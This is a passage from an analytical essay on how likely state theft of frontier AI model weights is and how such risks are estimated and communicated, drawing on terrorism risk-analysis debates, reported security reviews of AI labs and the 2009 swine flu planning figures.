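The option is worth less if the lab might not use it. If there is only an even chance that managers under commercial pressure would activate SL5 in time, the expected benefit halves and the threshold doubles to about 22%. Preparation can also go out of date, for example if the lab buys shielded equipment for chips that it later stops using. Sunstein mentions the more general argument for waiting, that more information may turn an unknown probability into a known one. He adds that delay has its own disadvantages, and these could be very large when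 building takes five years.

### Cautious guesses multiply

A lab that has to guess C, L, s0, s1 and p may err on the side of safety with each guess. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser criticised American regulators for doing this when estimating cancer risks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, that people spent their whole lives at the most polluted spot, and that humans were as sensitive as the most sensitive animals tested. Officials usually saw only the resulting "plausible upper bound", not the most likely figure.

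Pessimistic assumptions may each look reasonable, but their effects multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and an analyst uses twice the expected value of each, the estimate is 2⁵, or 32, times too high.

The same thing can happen at a lab. Suppose its best estimates are a 2% chance of an attempt each year, a 0.3 reduction in the chance of success, and a $50 billion loss. The defence then prevents an expected loss of $300 million a year, which doesn't justify a cost of $1 billion. If the analyst doubles all three figures to be safe, the estimated benefit rises to $2.4 billion and the lab builds the defence, and its managers may never learn that the analyst's caution decided the matter.

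Percentiles compound too. Many uncertain quantities are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so they are as likely to be ten times above the middle estimate as ten times below it. Suppose a risk is the product of three independent lognormal factors with equal spread, and an analyst sets each at its 95th percentile, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle on the logarithmic scale. The three logarithms add up to 3 × 1.645 standard deviations, but the standard deviation of their sum is only √3 times that of one factor. The product therefore lies this far above its own middle:

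3 × 1.645 / √3 ≈ 2.85 standard deviations

This is about the 99.8th percentile. Each input has a 1 in 20 chance of being too low, but the result has a chance of only about 1 in 450. If the 95th percentile of each factor is ten times its middle value, the analyst's answer is 1,000 times the middle estimate, while the true 95th percentile of the product is only about 54 times. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, describes the general rule and notes that the size of the effect depends on the number of inputs, how uncertain they are and which percentile the analyst chooses. (A probability can't exceed 1, so the lognormal model fits a lab's estimates only approximately.)

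The exaggeration would do less harm if it were the same for every risk, because a lab could still rank its problems correctly. Nichols and Zeckhauser showed that uneven exaggeration can reverse the ranking. If substance A is twice as dangerous as B, but analysts overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold, B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A. They found that the most uncertain risks were the most likely to be overestimated. An AI lab's most uncertain risk is probably theft by a top-tier state attacker, about which RAND's experts disagreed most. A lab that uses cautious figures for every risk may therefore spend too much on defending against the strongest states and too little on defending against criminals and insiders.

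Official estimates can also be too low. Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, in which a health official at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration defended risk experts, suggested that Congress may be wrong to call them overcautious. In an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser's own article, the EPA estimated how many deaths from heart disease and strokes might be prevented by reducing lead in petrol, but counted only white men aged 40 to 59 because the best data were for that group. A lab makes a similar mistake if it counts only the attack methods it has tested. Cautious figures elsewhere won't reliably cancel this out, since nobody knows how large either error is.

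Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended estimating risks as accurately as possible and applying caution when deciding what to do about them. In their example, many people would pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down, although the expected loss is only $100. They pay double because they dislike the risk, and they don't have to exaggerate the chance of a fire to justify it.

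A lab can do the same. If it is willing to pay twice the expected loss to avoid an irreversible theft, its break-even probability in the basic case falls from 4% to 2%. If it estimated a 3% chance of an attempt, it could then build the defence and tell the public both the estimate and that it chose to pay extra for safety. Critics of the spending could dispute the extra payment without arguing about what foreign states are planning.

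## What is known about how likely a top-tier attack is

A lab that has calculated a break-even probability of 4% still has to judge whether the real chance of an attempt is higher or lower. Terrorism analysts have similarly argued for years about whether anyone can usefully estimate the probability of what an intelligent enemy will do. There is much less public evidence about AI labs than about terrorism.

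### Combining the chance of an attempt with the chance of success

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that there is a 0.3 chance that a top-tier state attacker will try to steal a particular lab's best model this year, and a 0.8 chance that an attempt would succeed. The chance of a theft this year is then:

0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

The chance of an attempt is usually harder to estimate than the chance that an attempt would succeed. Testers can help narrow down the chance of success, which RAND's feasibility scores also address. If that chance is between 70% and 90%, but the chance of an attempt could be anything from 2% to 50%, the chance of a theft is between 1.4% and 45%, and better testing would hardly narrow that range.

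A likelihood claim also has to specify which labs it covers, because a theft from at least one lab can be likely even when a theft from any particular lab is unlikely. If five labs each face a 24% risk and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one has its model stolen is 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75%.

The chance of success has to be the chance at the times when a state chooses to attack. Suppose a lab has a serious security hole in half of all years. In those years, the chance that a state tries is 0.5 and the chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.9. In the other years, the chances are 0.1 and 0.3. The average chance of an attempt is 0.3 and the chance of a theft is 0.24, as before. But an analyst who tested the lab in randomly chosen years would find an average chance of success of 0.6 and multiply it by 0.3 to get 0.18, which is too low because attempts are more common when the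 lab is weak.

### The dispute over probabilities for intelligent enemies

A standard formula in terrorism research is risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 works, found that the field generally defines risk by these three quantities. The break-even calculation for an AI lab uses the same formula when it multiplies the chance of a theft by the damage it would do.

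Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that methods based on this formula can direct money to the wrong defences. One objection is that the formula ignores correlations between its terms, such as the one between security holes and attempted attacks, and that these correlations can reverse a ranking of risks.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices in its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism, using a method developed for reactor accidents. For each of 28 biological agents, it built an event tree, a diagram in which each event branches into several possible outcomes. Each tree had 17 stages, starting with how often terrorists would attack. Experts estimated thousands of probabilities, including the chance that terrorists would choose a particular target, and DHS then used a computer to model these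 choices as random events.

The US National Research Council's review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), criticised how DHS had estimated the risk of bioterrorism. Terrorists look at the defences and choose an attack that will do the damage they want, but in DHS's model their choices didn't depend on how much damage an attack would do. DHS had also rescaled the results so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to 1, and its report didn't give the scaling factor. The review pointed out that readers could therefore see which agents were riskier, but not how many deaths DHS expected from any of them.

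The committee advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. But it recommended modeling intelligent attackers "in addition to using event trees", and kept probabilities for events that don't depend on anyone's choices.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagined experts ranking five possible attacks by likelihood and an attacker who learns the ranking. An attacker who expects the top two to be well defended and the bottom two to fail will choose the third, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker may choose whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed. The experts will then be right, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

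A public ranking of AI labs by how weak their security is could help a state choose which one to attack. A general estimate, such as a 5% chance that a state will attack some AI lab this year, is less of a problem because it doesn't point to a target.

Even a secret estimate can mislead if the attacker knows something the analyst doesn't. Brown and Cox invented this record of past attacks:

| Attackers | Successes with method A | Successes with method B |
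|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often with B. A looks about four times as dangerous in the totals only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. An analyst who sees only the totals will spend the budget on stopping A, and if the new defences push attackers to B, each group's success rate will roughly double. A lab could make the same mistake if its incident log doesn't separate criminals from states.

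### The defence of probabilistic methods

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, had defended the formula as a useful first indicator of risk. They argued that every probability depends on what the person estimating it knows, whether it concerns terrorists, earthquakes or machines. On this view, a 5% estimate of an attack describes an analyst's uncertainty and doesn't imply that the attacker acts at random.

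In response to the critique, Ezell argued that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that small invented examples can't show whether the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. They also pointed out that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, which is correct but doesn't show how often the formula fails in practice.

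Another of Brown and Cox's examples suggests that the two sides disagree less than their language implies. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A success would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both. If the attacker has to choose without seeing the defenses, B is the better choice, so the defender should concentrate on B.

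But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A. The expected number of lives saved is:

- by defending only against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- by defending against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The defender should now protect against both. This calculation also uses probabilities, but derives them from what the attacker could learn. Brown and Cox accept that such modelling is possible. For a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out, they recommend listing the probabilities consistent with the evidence and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In this example, the chance that the attacker chooses A could be 0%, 30% or 40%.

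An AI lab can follow this advice by using a range for the chance of an attempt and stating what it assumes about the attacker, but it can't treat the range as a measurement. Brown and Cox also recommend spending on resilience, so that a system keeps working after an attack. This is less useful against theft because a lab can't recover stolen weights.

They were more dismissive of expert forecasts, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book as evidence that experts predict other countries' actions slightly worse than chance. In Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, some participants predicted geopolitical events much better than chance. However, those participants usually found out fairly soon whether they had been right, and someone forecasting secret thefts may never find out.

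A good forecasting record can also be misleading. Ezell mentioned a US military project that aimed to predict international crises with 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation that found a crude model could come close to the project's targets by relying on past events, but would miss every new conflict. Similarly, someone who predicts each year that no theft of a frontier model will be confirmed may be right for many years without learning anything about the danger.

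### What game theory adds

Game-theoretic models calculate the attacker's choice from what the attacker wants and knows. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* reported that Cox favoured a two-level version, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses accordingly. A National Academies committee described a version with a third step, in which the defender limits the damage after the attack. Brown helped develop that version, so the committee's proposals and Brown and Cox's paper aren't fully independent.

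These models assume that the attacker can see the defences and chooses the attack that does the most damage. This assumption is cautious, because the defender will do better than the model predicts if the attacker wants something else. But the models also assume that the attacker always attacks. To turn DHS's event tree into one of these models, the committee proposed deleting the stage that estimated how often terrorists would attack. The result can help a defender decide what to protect, but it gives no probability of an attack to report to the public.

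A model can estimate the chance of an attempt if it lets the attacker stay at home. Suppose a state tries to steal an AI model whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost:

s × V > K

Here, s is the chance of success, V is what the model is worth to the state, and K is the cost of the operation, including the value of what the same specialists could have stolen elsewhere. In this example, K is $2 billion, and an analyst who doesn't know V thinks it is equally likely to be $1 billion, $3 billion, $4 billion or $10 billion.

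| | Weak defence | Strong defence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (s) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The state tries if V is above | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Chance of an attempt | 75% | 25% |
| Chance of a theft | 60% | 10% |

If the analyst had assumed a constant 75% chance of an attempt, the strong defence would have appeared to reduce the chance of theft only to 30%. The analyst's model accounts for the possibility that a state may give up on a hard target, but the 75% and 25% come directly from the analyst's guesses about V. Somebody who thinks the AI model is worth at least $10 billion to the state will conclude that the state will certainly try to steal it in both cases.

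The example also assumes that the state knows about the stronger defence. If it doesn't, it will still try 75% of the time, and the chance of a theft will be 30%. Brown and Cox note that revealing credible information about defences can sometimes deter an attack. A lab could therefore gain from publicising a defence that, like the ciphers Kerckhoffs wanted, works even when the attacker knows about it.

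### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. None seems to have come to light since. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models are different because both companies had already given copies to outsiders.

Three cases that people often mention alongside state theft involve something other than weights.

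| Case | Who acted | What they took | Did a state direct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation campaigns, since at least late 2024 | Six Chinese AI companies, according to US agencies | Answers from American models | The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew |
| OpenAI intrusion, early 2023 | An unnamed hacker | Details from employees' discussions of OpenAI's technology | OpenAI's executives knew of no link to a state |
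| Google trade secrets, 2022–23 | Linwei Ding, a Google engineer | More than 2,000 pages of confidential information | Prosecutors didn't prove that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government |

The distillation advisory of September 2026 is the most detailed official accusation. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) over millions of exchanges. The agencies consider this extraction the core of the companies' development strategy. Moonshot AI, for example, trained its Kimi-K3 model on a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Some companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

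The Chinese companies needed only customer access to the models, which they often got through intermediaries and in breach of the American companies' terms. Isolating the servers that hold the weights would therefore not stop distillation while the lab kept selling access to the model.

The advisory is specific enough for outsiders to check, and at least one detail looks wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic didn't release those two until August and September 2025. This doesn't undermine the main accusation, which OpenAI and Anthropic had already made against three of the companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander",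 according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

"Likely with Chinese government awareness" is also a weaker claim than that the government ordered the campaigns, since a government can know what its companies are doing without directing them. The headline of Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) doesn't make this distinction, although the article names the companies.

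The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems but not the systems where it builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told employees and the board in April 2023. They didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Since OpenAI didn't involve the FBI, the public has only the company's assessment of who was responsible. The case also shows that a frontier lab can know about a break-in for more than a year before the public does.

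Ding's case is weaker evidence of state espionage than it was at the start of 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the jury's convictions for stealing trade secrets but overturned those for economic espionage, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing the remaining convictions.

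Ding did seek official support, which is different from stealing on a government's orders. At the end of 2023 he applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's government and wrote that he planned to help China develop internationally competitive computing power. In October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four Chinese investment entities, but the law it used covers anyone who engages in or benefits from a significant theft of trade secrets, so the sanctions don't show that a state was involved. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage, two months after the judge had overturned that conviction.

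### What a record without confirmed thefts can show

The absence of confirmed weight thefts limits how common they can be, but only if thefts usually become public. Suppose there have been five frontier labs for four years, or 20 lab-years, and that each lab has the same independent chance of losing its weights each year. If every theft became public, a yearly chance of 14% would result in no known thefts only about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Statisticians would usually treat 14% as roughly the highest rate consistent with the record.

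Now suppose that only one theft in ten becomes public. Even if a state stole from every lab every year, the chance that nobody would have heard of any of the 20 thefts is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

The public record can't rule out even this extreme possibility by the same standard. Other evidence may make it implausible, including RAND's estimate that leading states can run only a handful of top-priority operations a year. But the clean record alone is only weak evidence that a top-tier attack is unlikely, and it can't show that one is likely.

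The known cases suggest that frontier labs should expect somebody to try to take their secrets in any given year. Insiders and outside hackers have both taken secrets from leading AI developers, and Chinese companies have very probably copied the abilities of American models on a large scale through distillation. But we can't estimate from these cases how often top-tier state attackers try to steal weights, because no such attempt has been publicly confirmed. An official who has seen secret evidence may be able to give a better estimate.

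### Forecasts of weight theft

Some prominent predictions of theft don't give the probability a planner needs. The 10% figure from the security expert in *Situational Awareness* assumes that China has made the theft its top priority, so it estimates the chance of success given an attempt. Aschenbrenner's own prediction of leaked breakthroughs had a deadline but no probability. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, China steals an American lab's best model in February 2027. A scenario can describe how a theft might happen, but each added detail makes that exact story less likely.

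A useful forecast would specify the kind of attacker, the labs, the period and what counts as a theft. It would also give separate probabilities for an attempt and for success, so that readers who disagreed could tell which estimate they dispute.

Forecasters would still have trouble checking their results. A forecast of "publicly confirmed" theft can be checked, but it leaves out thefts that stay secret. If the chance of a theft is 24% and one theft in four becomes public within the year, the chance of a publicly confirmed theft is 6%. A reader who took that as the chance of any theft would underestimate the risk by a factor of four. Asking about all thefts avoids this error, but if no theft comes to light, nobody can tell whether a forecast of 2% was better than one of 24%.

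## How a planning assumption becomes a public prediction

Few people will read a forecast that separates the chance of an attempt from the chance of success. Most hear about state attackers from headlines, speeches and social media posts, where an engineer's design decision may already have become alarming news.

| Wording | Kind of statement | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "We design for a state attacker" | Design decision | The cost of the defence, the loss from a theft and a rough idea of the risk |
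| "A state could steal the model" | Conditional claim | Tests of the lab's defences and the state's record against other targets |
| "Assume a state has stolen the model" | An instruction to planners, or a belief | For an instruction, the same reasons as for the design; for a belief, evidence of a theft |
| "States are stealing AI models" | Factual claim | Intrusion logs, intelligence or an arrest |

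A statement can move down this table without anyone lying. People who explain why they design against a state naturally add that a state could succeed, and whoever repeats this may leave out "if it tried". The word "assume" then causes most of the misunderstanding, because it can mean setting up a test, as when an engineer says "assume the attacker has the password", or stating a belief, as when a host says "I assume you've eaten". A listener who takes the engineer's sentence in the second sense will think the attacker has the password.

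### Assume breach

Security engineers have a maxim, "assume breach", that can easily cause this confusion. It is part of an approach called zero trust. Older company networks had strong outer defenses but few checks on anyone inside. Under zero trust, the system checks every request, even one from an employee's desk.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tells defenders to assume an attacker is already present and to trust their own network no more than anyone else's. The National Security Agency gave similar advice in *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021), advising organisations to refuse access by default and to examine every user, device and flow of data.

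A lab can apply the rule by supposing that an attacker controls one researcher's laptop and working out what the attacker could reach from there. If the attacker could reach the model weights, the lab might require a second person's approval to copy them, or limit how fast data can leave the server. The exercise is useful even if no laptop has been compromised, just as Shannon's theory is useful even if the enemy doesn't yet know which cipher is being used.

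The NSA's guidance also describes zero trust as assuming that a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred". Taken literally, this is a likelihood claim. It is a reasonable one for a large organisation, because "breach" covers so much. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees and each has a 0.1% chance of losing a password to a thief this year. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one such breach is:

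1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Almost every big company has probably had a breach in this sense. But stealing a password is very different from stealing model weights, and the thief is much more likely to be a criminal than a spy. The sentence "the NSA thinks AI labs have probably been breached" would be close to the agency's wording but would mislead readers. The guidance is also the same for a hospital or a tax office, so it can't be evidence about AI labs in particular.

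### Andreessen's "own assumption"

The best-known claim that China is already inside the labs comes from an argument on X in March 2024. The investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, had defended the company against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Marc Andreessen, another investor and a supporter of open-source AI, accused Khosla of lobbying to ban it. Khosla asked whether Andreessen would open-source the Manhattan Project (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*).

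Andreessen answered by taking the comparison literally. He began his post with "Let's assume, for discussion", and asked readers to assume that AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943 and that the danger was the Chinese Communist Party getting hold of it. A lab that took this seriously would have strict vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards day and night. Andreessen wrote that OpenAI had the opposite, and that China could get in simply by bribing the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. He wrote, "My own assumption is that all such American AI labs are fully penetrated", and added that China was downloading their research and code every night.

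Marc Andreessen concluded that OpenAI "must be immediately nationalized", as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*. He then replied to himself, "Of course every part of this is absurd."

Andreessen meant the post to embarrass Khosla. It implied that if AI really was like the bomb, the government should take over OpenAI, which Khosla had invested in. The worse OpenAI's security looked, the stronger this conclusion became. His argument relied on the spies, but the post as quoted in the press includes no evidence that they existed.

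It is hard to tell how much of it the investor believed. Confino took it as a thought exercise, but "my own assumption" sounds like a sincere aside. The investor's first reasons for calling the argument absurd were that AI is maths and not a nuclear weapon, that everybody should be free to develop it, and that governments shouldn't nationalise AI companies. None of these contradicts the claim about China. Even if he meant the claim, it was a guess with no stated source.

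Musk added that it "would certainly be easy for a state actor to steal their IP". This claim is conditional, but Hetzner used it to support the idea that OpenAI could tempt Chinese spies. The headline also presented the espionage point as Andreessen's straightforward opinion, although Hetzner explained in the article that Andreessen didn't want the government to intervene.

Khosla agreed that leading AI companies needed better security and that the government should help provide it. He and Andreessen could agree on this without settling whether China was downloading anything.

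### How "Lock Down the Labs" reused the post

Three months later, Aschenbrenner quoted the passage in *Situational Awareness*, his essay calling for much stronger security at AI labs. His quotation starts after "Let's assume, for discussion" and leaves out Andreessen's later remark that every part was absurd. Aschenbrenner kept the words "my own assumption", so the guess still reads as a guess, but a reader who sees only the quotation has no reason to suspect that it came from a mock argument. Aschenbrenner also takes seriously the comparison with the atomic bomb that Andreessen was ridiculing.

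Aschenbrenner's own sentences are a mixture of conditional and likelihood claims.

| Wording in the essay | Kind of claim | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "If we can't keep model weights secure, we're just building AGI for the CCP" | Conditional on weak security | Whether China tries to steal them, and succeeds |
| "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" within one to two years | Likelihood, with a period | A probability, and any condition |
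| Unless labs improve their security within one to two years, "we may well irreversibly supply China" with those breakthroughs | Likelihood, conditional on weak security | A probability more exact than "may well" |

The last two are versions of the same prediction. In the more careful one, labs could still prevent the leak by improving their security, and it might not happen even if they did nothing. In the other, near the top of the essay, the leak will happen. Someone who summarises the essay from its opening will quote Aschenbrenner accurately but leave out the condition.

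The essay isn't consistently alarmist. Aschenbrenner writes that intelligence agencies would do whatever it takes to get into the labs once they "wake up to AGI", which leaves the timing open. But readers have to combine this with his later concession about China's present effort to see that he isn't describing an all-out attack already under way.

### The security reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two unnamed sources, that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at level 3.

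Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had described the reviews. It said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems, Faisal reported. Reuters could not verify the story, and neither company immediately answered requests for comment.

Anthropic's objection is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, because outside reviewers can miss a lab's hidden protections as well as its hidden mistakes. But the objection does little to weaken the main criticism, which Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report supports. According to a blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designed its current protections against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It treated sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope", and added that no frontier developer could stop them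 yet.

News organisations reported the finding differently. The Hindustan Times headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026), is short, alarming and accurate. *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, led with the fear that Chinese hackers could steal the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. That claim is still about what could happen, but it is easier to mistake for news of an attack because it specifies who would steal what.

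Two other articles changed the meaning. The summary above Mehta's article put both companies "below the required" level 3, although the article itself had "at or below", and no lab is required to follow RAND's levels, which are a guide. Zougkalas (2026) wrote in a subheading of *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, an article for HuffPost's Greek edition, that the model weights were in hackers' sights, which implies that hackers are trying to get them. The text below it explains only what weights are and why somebody might want them.

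Readers can infer from the reviews that a leading state would have a good chance of stealing a model from either company if it ran a serious operation, and that both companies can stop many criminal groups. The reviews don't show that any state is trying to steal a model or has succeeded.

The finding should still make people more worried. Suppose a reader thought there was a 10% chance that a state would try to steal a particular lab's model next year, and a 50% chance that an attempt would succeed. If the reviews persuade the reader to raise the chance of success to 80%, the chance of a theft goes from 5% to 8%. The reader might also raise the 10%, since weak security makes an attempt more attractive, but only a little, because a state that wanted the model had probably examined the lab's defences long before journalists did. A lab with weak security may also be bad at noticing break-ins,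 so the lack of known thefts is less reassuring.

Evidence about attempts has to come from somewhere else. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) reported that the chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about state espionage, said in November that foreign spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. This is a claim about attempts, and readers could reasonably ask which companies are targeted, how often, and how Strider knows. The labs' hiring of intelligence officers adds little evidence of attempts, because a well-run lab would hire them before an attack.

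Anthropic gave a better reason to expect more attempts. ai.rud.is explains that stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison as labs check their customers more carefully and make distillation harder. This is an argument about the incentives that affect a thief's choices, not a report of an attack.

The phrase "out of scope" can mislead people in the opposite direction. Engineers use it for an attacker that the defences aren't designed to stop, but a hurried reader may think it means an attacker that nobody needs to worry about. The NRC had the same difficulty when it left aircraft out of the design basis threat while insisting that it wasn't dismissing them.

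### Sixty-five thousand deaths

The UK government gave the best-documented example of a planning figure that people heard as a forecast. In July 2009, early in the swine flu pandemic, it published assumptions to help hospitals and other services prepare. At worst, 30% of the population would fall ill and 0.35% of those people would die. With a population of about 62 million, this gives:

62,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.0035 ≈ 65,000 deaths

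If only 0.1% of the sick died, the figure would be about 19,000. The government called the higher figure part of a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible scenario used for planning. Planners had good reason to want such a figure, because a hospital that prepares only for the most likely number of patients will run out of beds if more arrive.

In September officials lowered the worst case to 19,000 deaths, and in October to 1,000, as it became clear that most cases were mild. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an independent review of the government's response, put the number of deaths at 457, and the July figure was more than 140 times that.

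Newspapers gave the figure of 65,000 deaths great prominence, but they did not invent a prediction. In *UK Newspapers' Representations of the 2009–10 Outbreak of Swine Flu*, Hilton and Hunt (2011) analysed 2,374 articles from eight national newspapers and concluded that the press had not, on the whole, exaggerated the danger. Reporters could correctly write that 65,000 people "could" die and still leave readers expecting about that many deaths.

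Critics treated the figure as a failed forecast. In January 2010 the *Guardian* columnist Simon Jenkins compared swine flu to Iraq's missing weapons of mass destruction. This was unfair to the planners, because a worst case isn't wrong just because it doesn't happen. But the government had published an exact-looking number without an equally prominent estimate of how likely it was, so people understandably made their own.

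Hine found the overall response proportionate and effective but criticized how officials had used and presented worst-case figures. She also wanted ministers to understand better what they can and can't learn from scientific advice early in an emergency. In 2011 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended telling the public about the most probable scenario as well as the worst one.

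British officials could count cases and deaths, and they cut their figure twice within about three months. Nobody can count secret copies of a model, so a frightening worst-case estimate for weight theft might circulate for years.

### How people hear risk

Part of the trouble may be that people give less weight to probability when an outcome frightens them. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people how much they would pay to avoid a bad outcome in an imagined experiment. Each person considered either losing $20 or receiving a short, painful but harmless electric shock, with either a 1% or a 99% chance of it happening. The table gives the median answers.

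| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a nearly certain loss of money as to avoid an unlikely one. For an electric shock, the ratio was only 1.4. Sunstein later called this kind of response probability neglect. If people react to a stolen superintelligence as they did to the shock, telling them the chance is 1% may frighten them almost as much as telling them it is 99%.

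The evidence for this is weaker than its fame suggests. Nobody in the study paid real money or risked a real shock. In another experiment in the same paper, people guaranteed the prize they chose tended to prefer $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star, while those given only a 1% chance of getting it tended to prefer the kiss. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated that experiment with thousands of people and didn't find the effect. It didn't repeat the experiment with shocks.

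Frightening people may also fail to make them act. In *The Cyber-Doom Effect*, Lawson, Yeo and colleagues (2016) studied Twitter posts about *American Blackout*, a National Geographic television drama in which a cyberattack cuts off America's electricity. They concluded that such stories can leave people fatalistic and less motivated to act, especially if the stories don't explain what would help. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and people who tweet about a disaster drama aren't typical of the public. Still, it is a reason for anyone trying to mobilise voters with warnings about spies to also explain what labs can do to defend against them.

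Readers may also misinterpret words for probabilities. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. The panel used "very likely" for a chance above 90% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%. The volunteers' estimates tended to be much closer to 50%.

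Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in a later study in 24 countries, *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014). They also found that people came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numbers, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)".

The public can also underestimate a risk, since a listener may take "almost certain" to mean something weaker than the speaker intended. But listeners are especially likely to exaggerate the threat of an unlikely theft, because they take "very unlikely" to mean a probability closer to 50% than the speaker intended, and a vivid description of the damage may make them care less about the probability anyway. Adding a number is an easy way to reduce the misreading, but it may do little to make listeners care about the probability.

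### A test for public statements

American intelligence agencies have rules for writing about uncertain threats. *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (2015), which sets their standards for analysis, requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. It also gives the words for likelihood fixed meanings:

| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
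| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

By this standard, the Harrises' statement that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab means there is at most a 5% chance that even one lab has escaped. They may have meant something weaker, but readers can't tell whether they did.

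The directive also distinguishes likelihood from confidence, and doesn't allow analysts to state both in the same sentence. Confidence describes how good the evidence for a judgement is. An analyst can have low confidence in a 10% estimate, for example because it depends on a single source.

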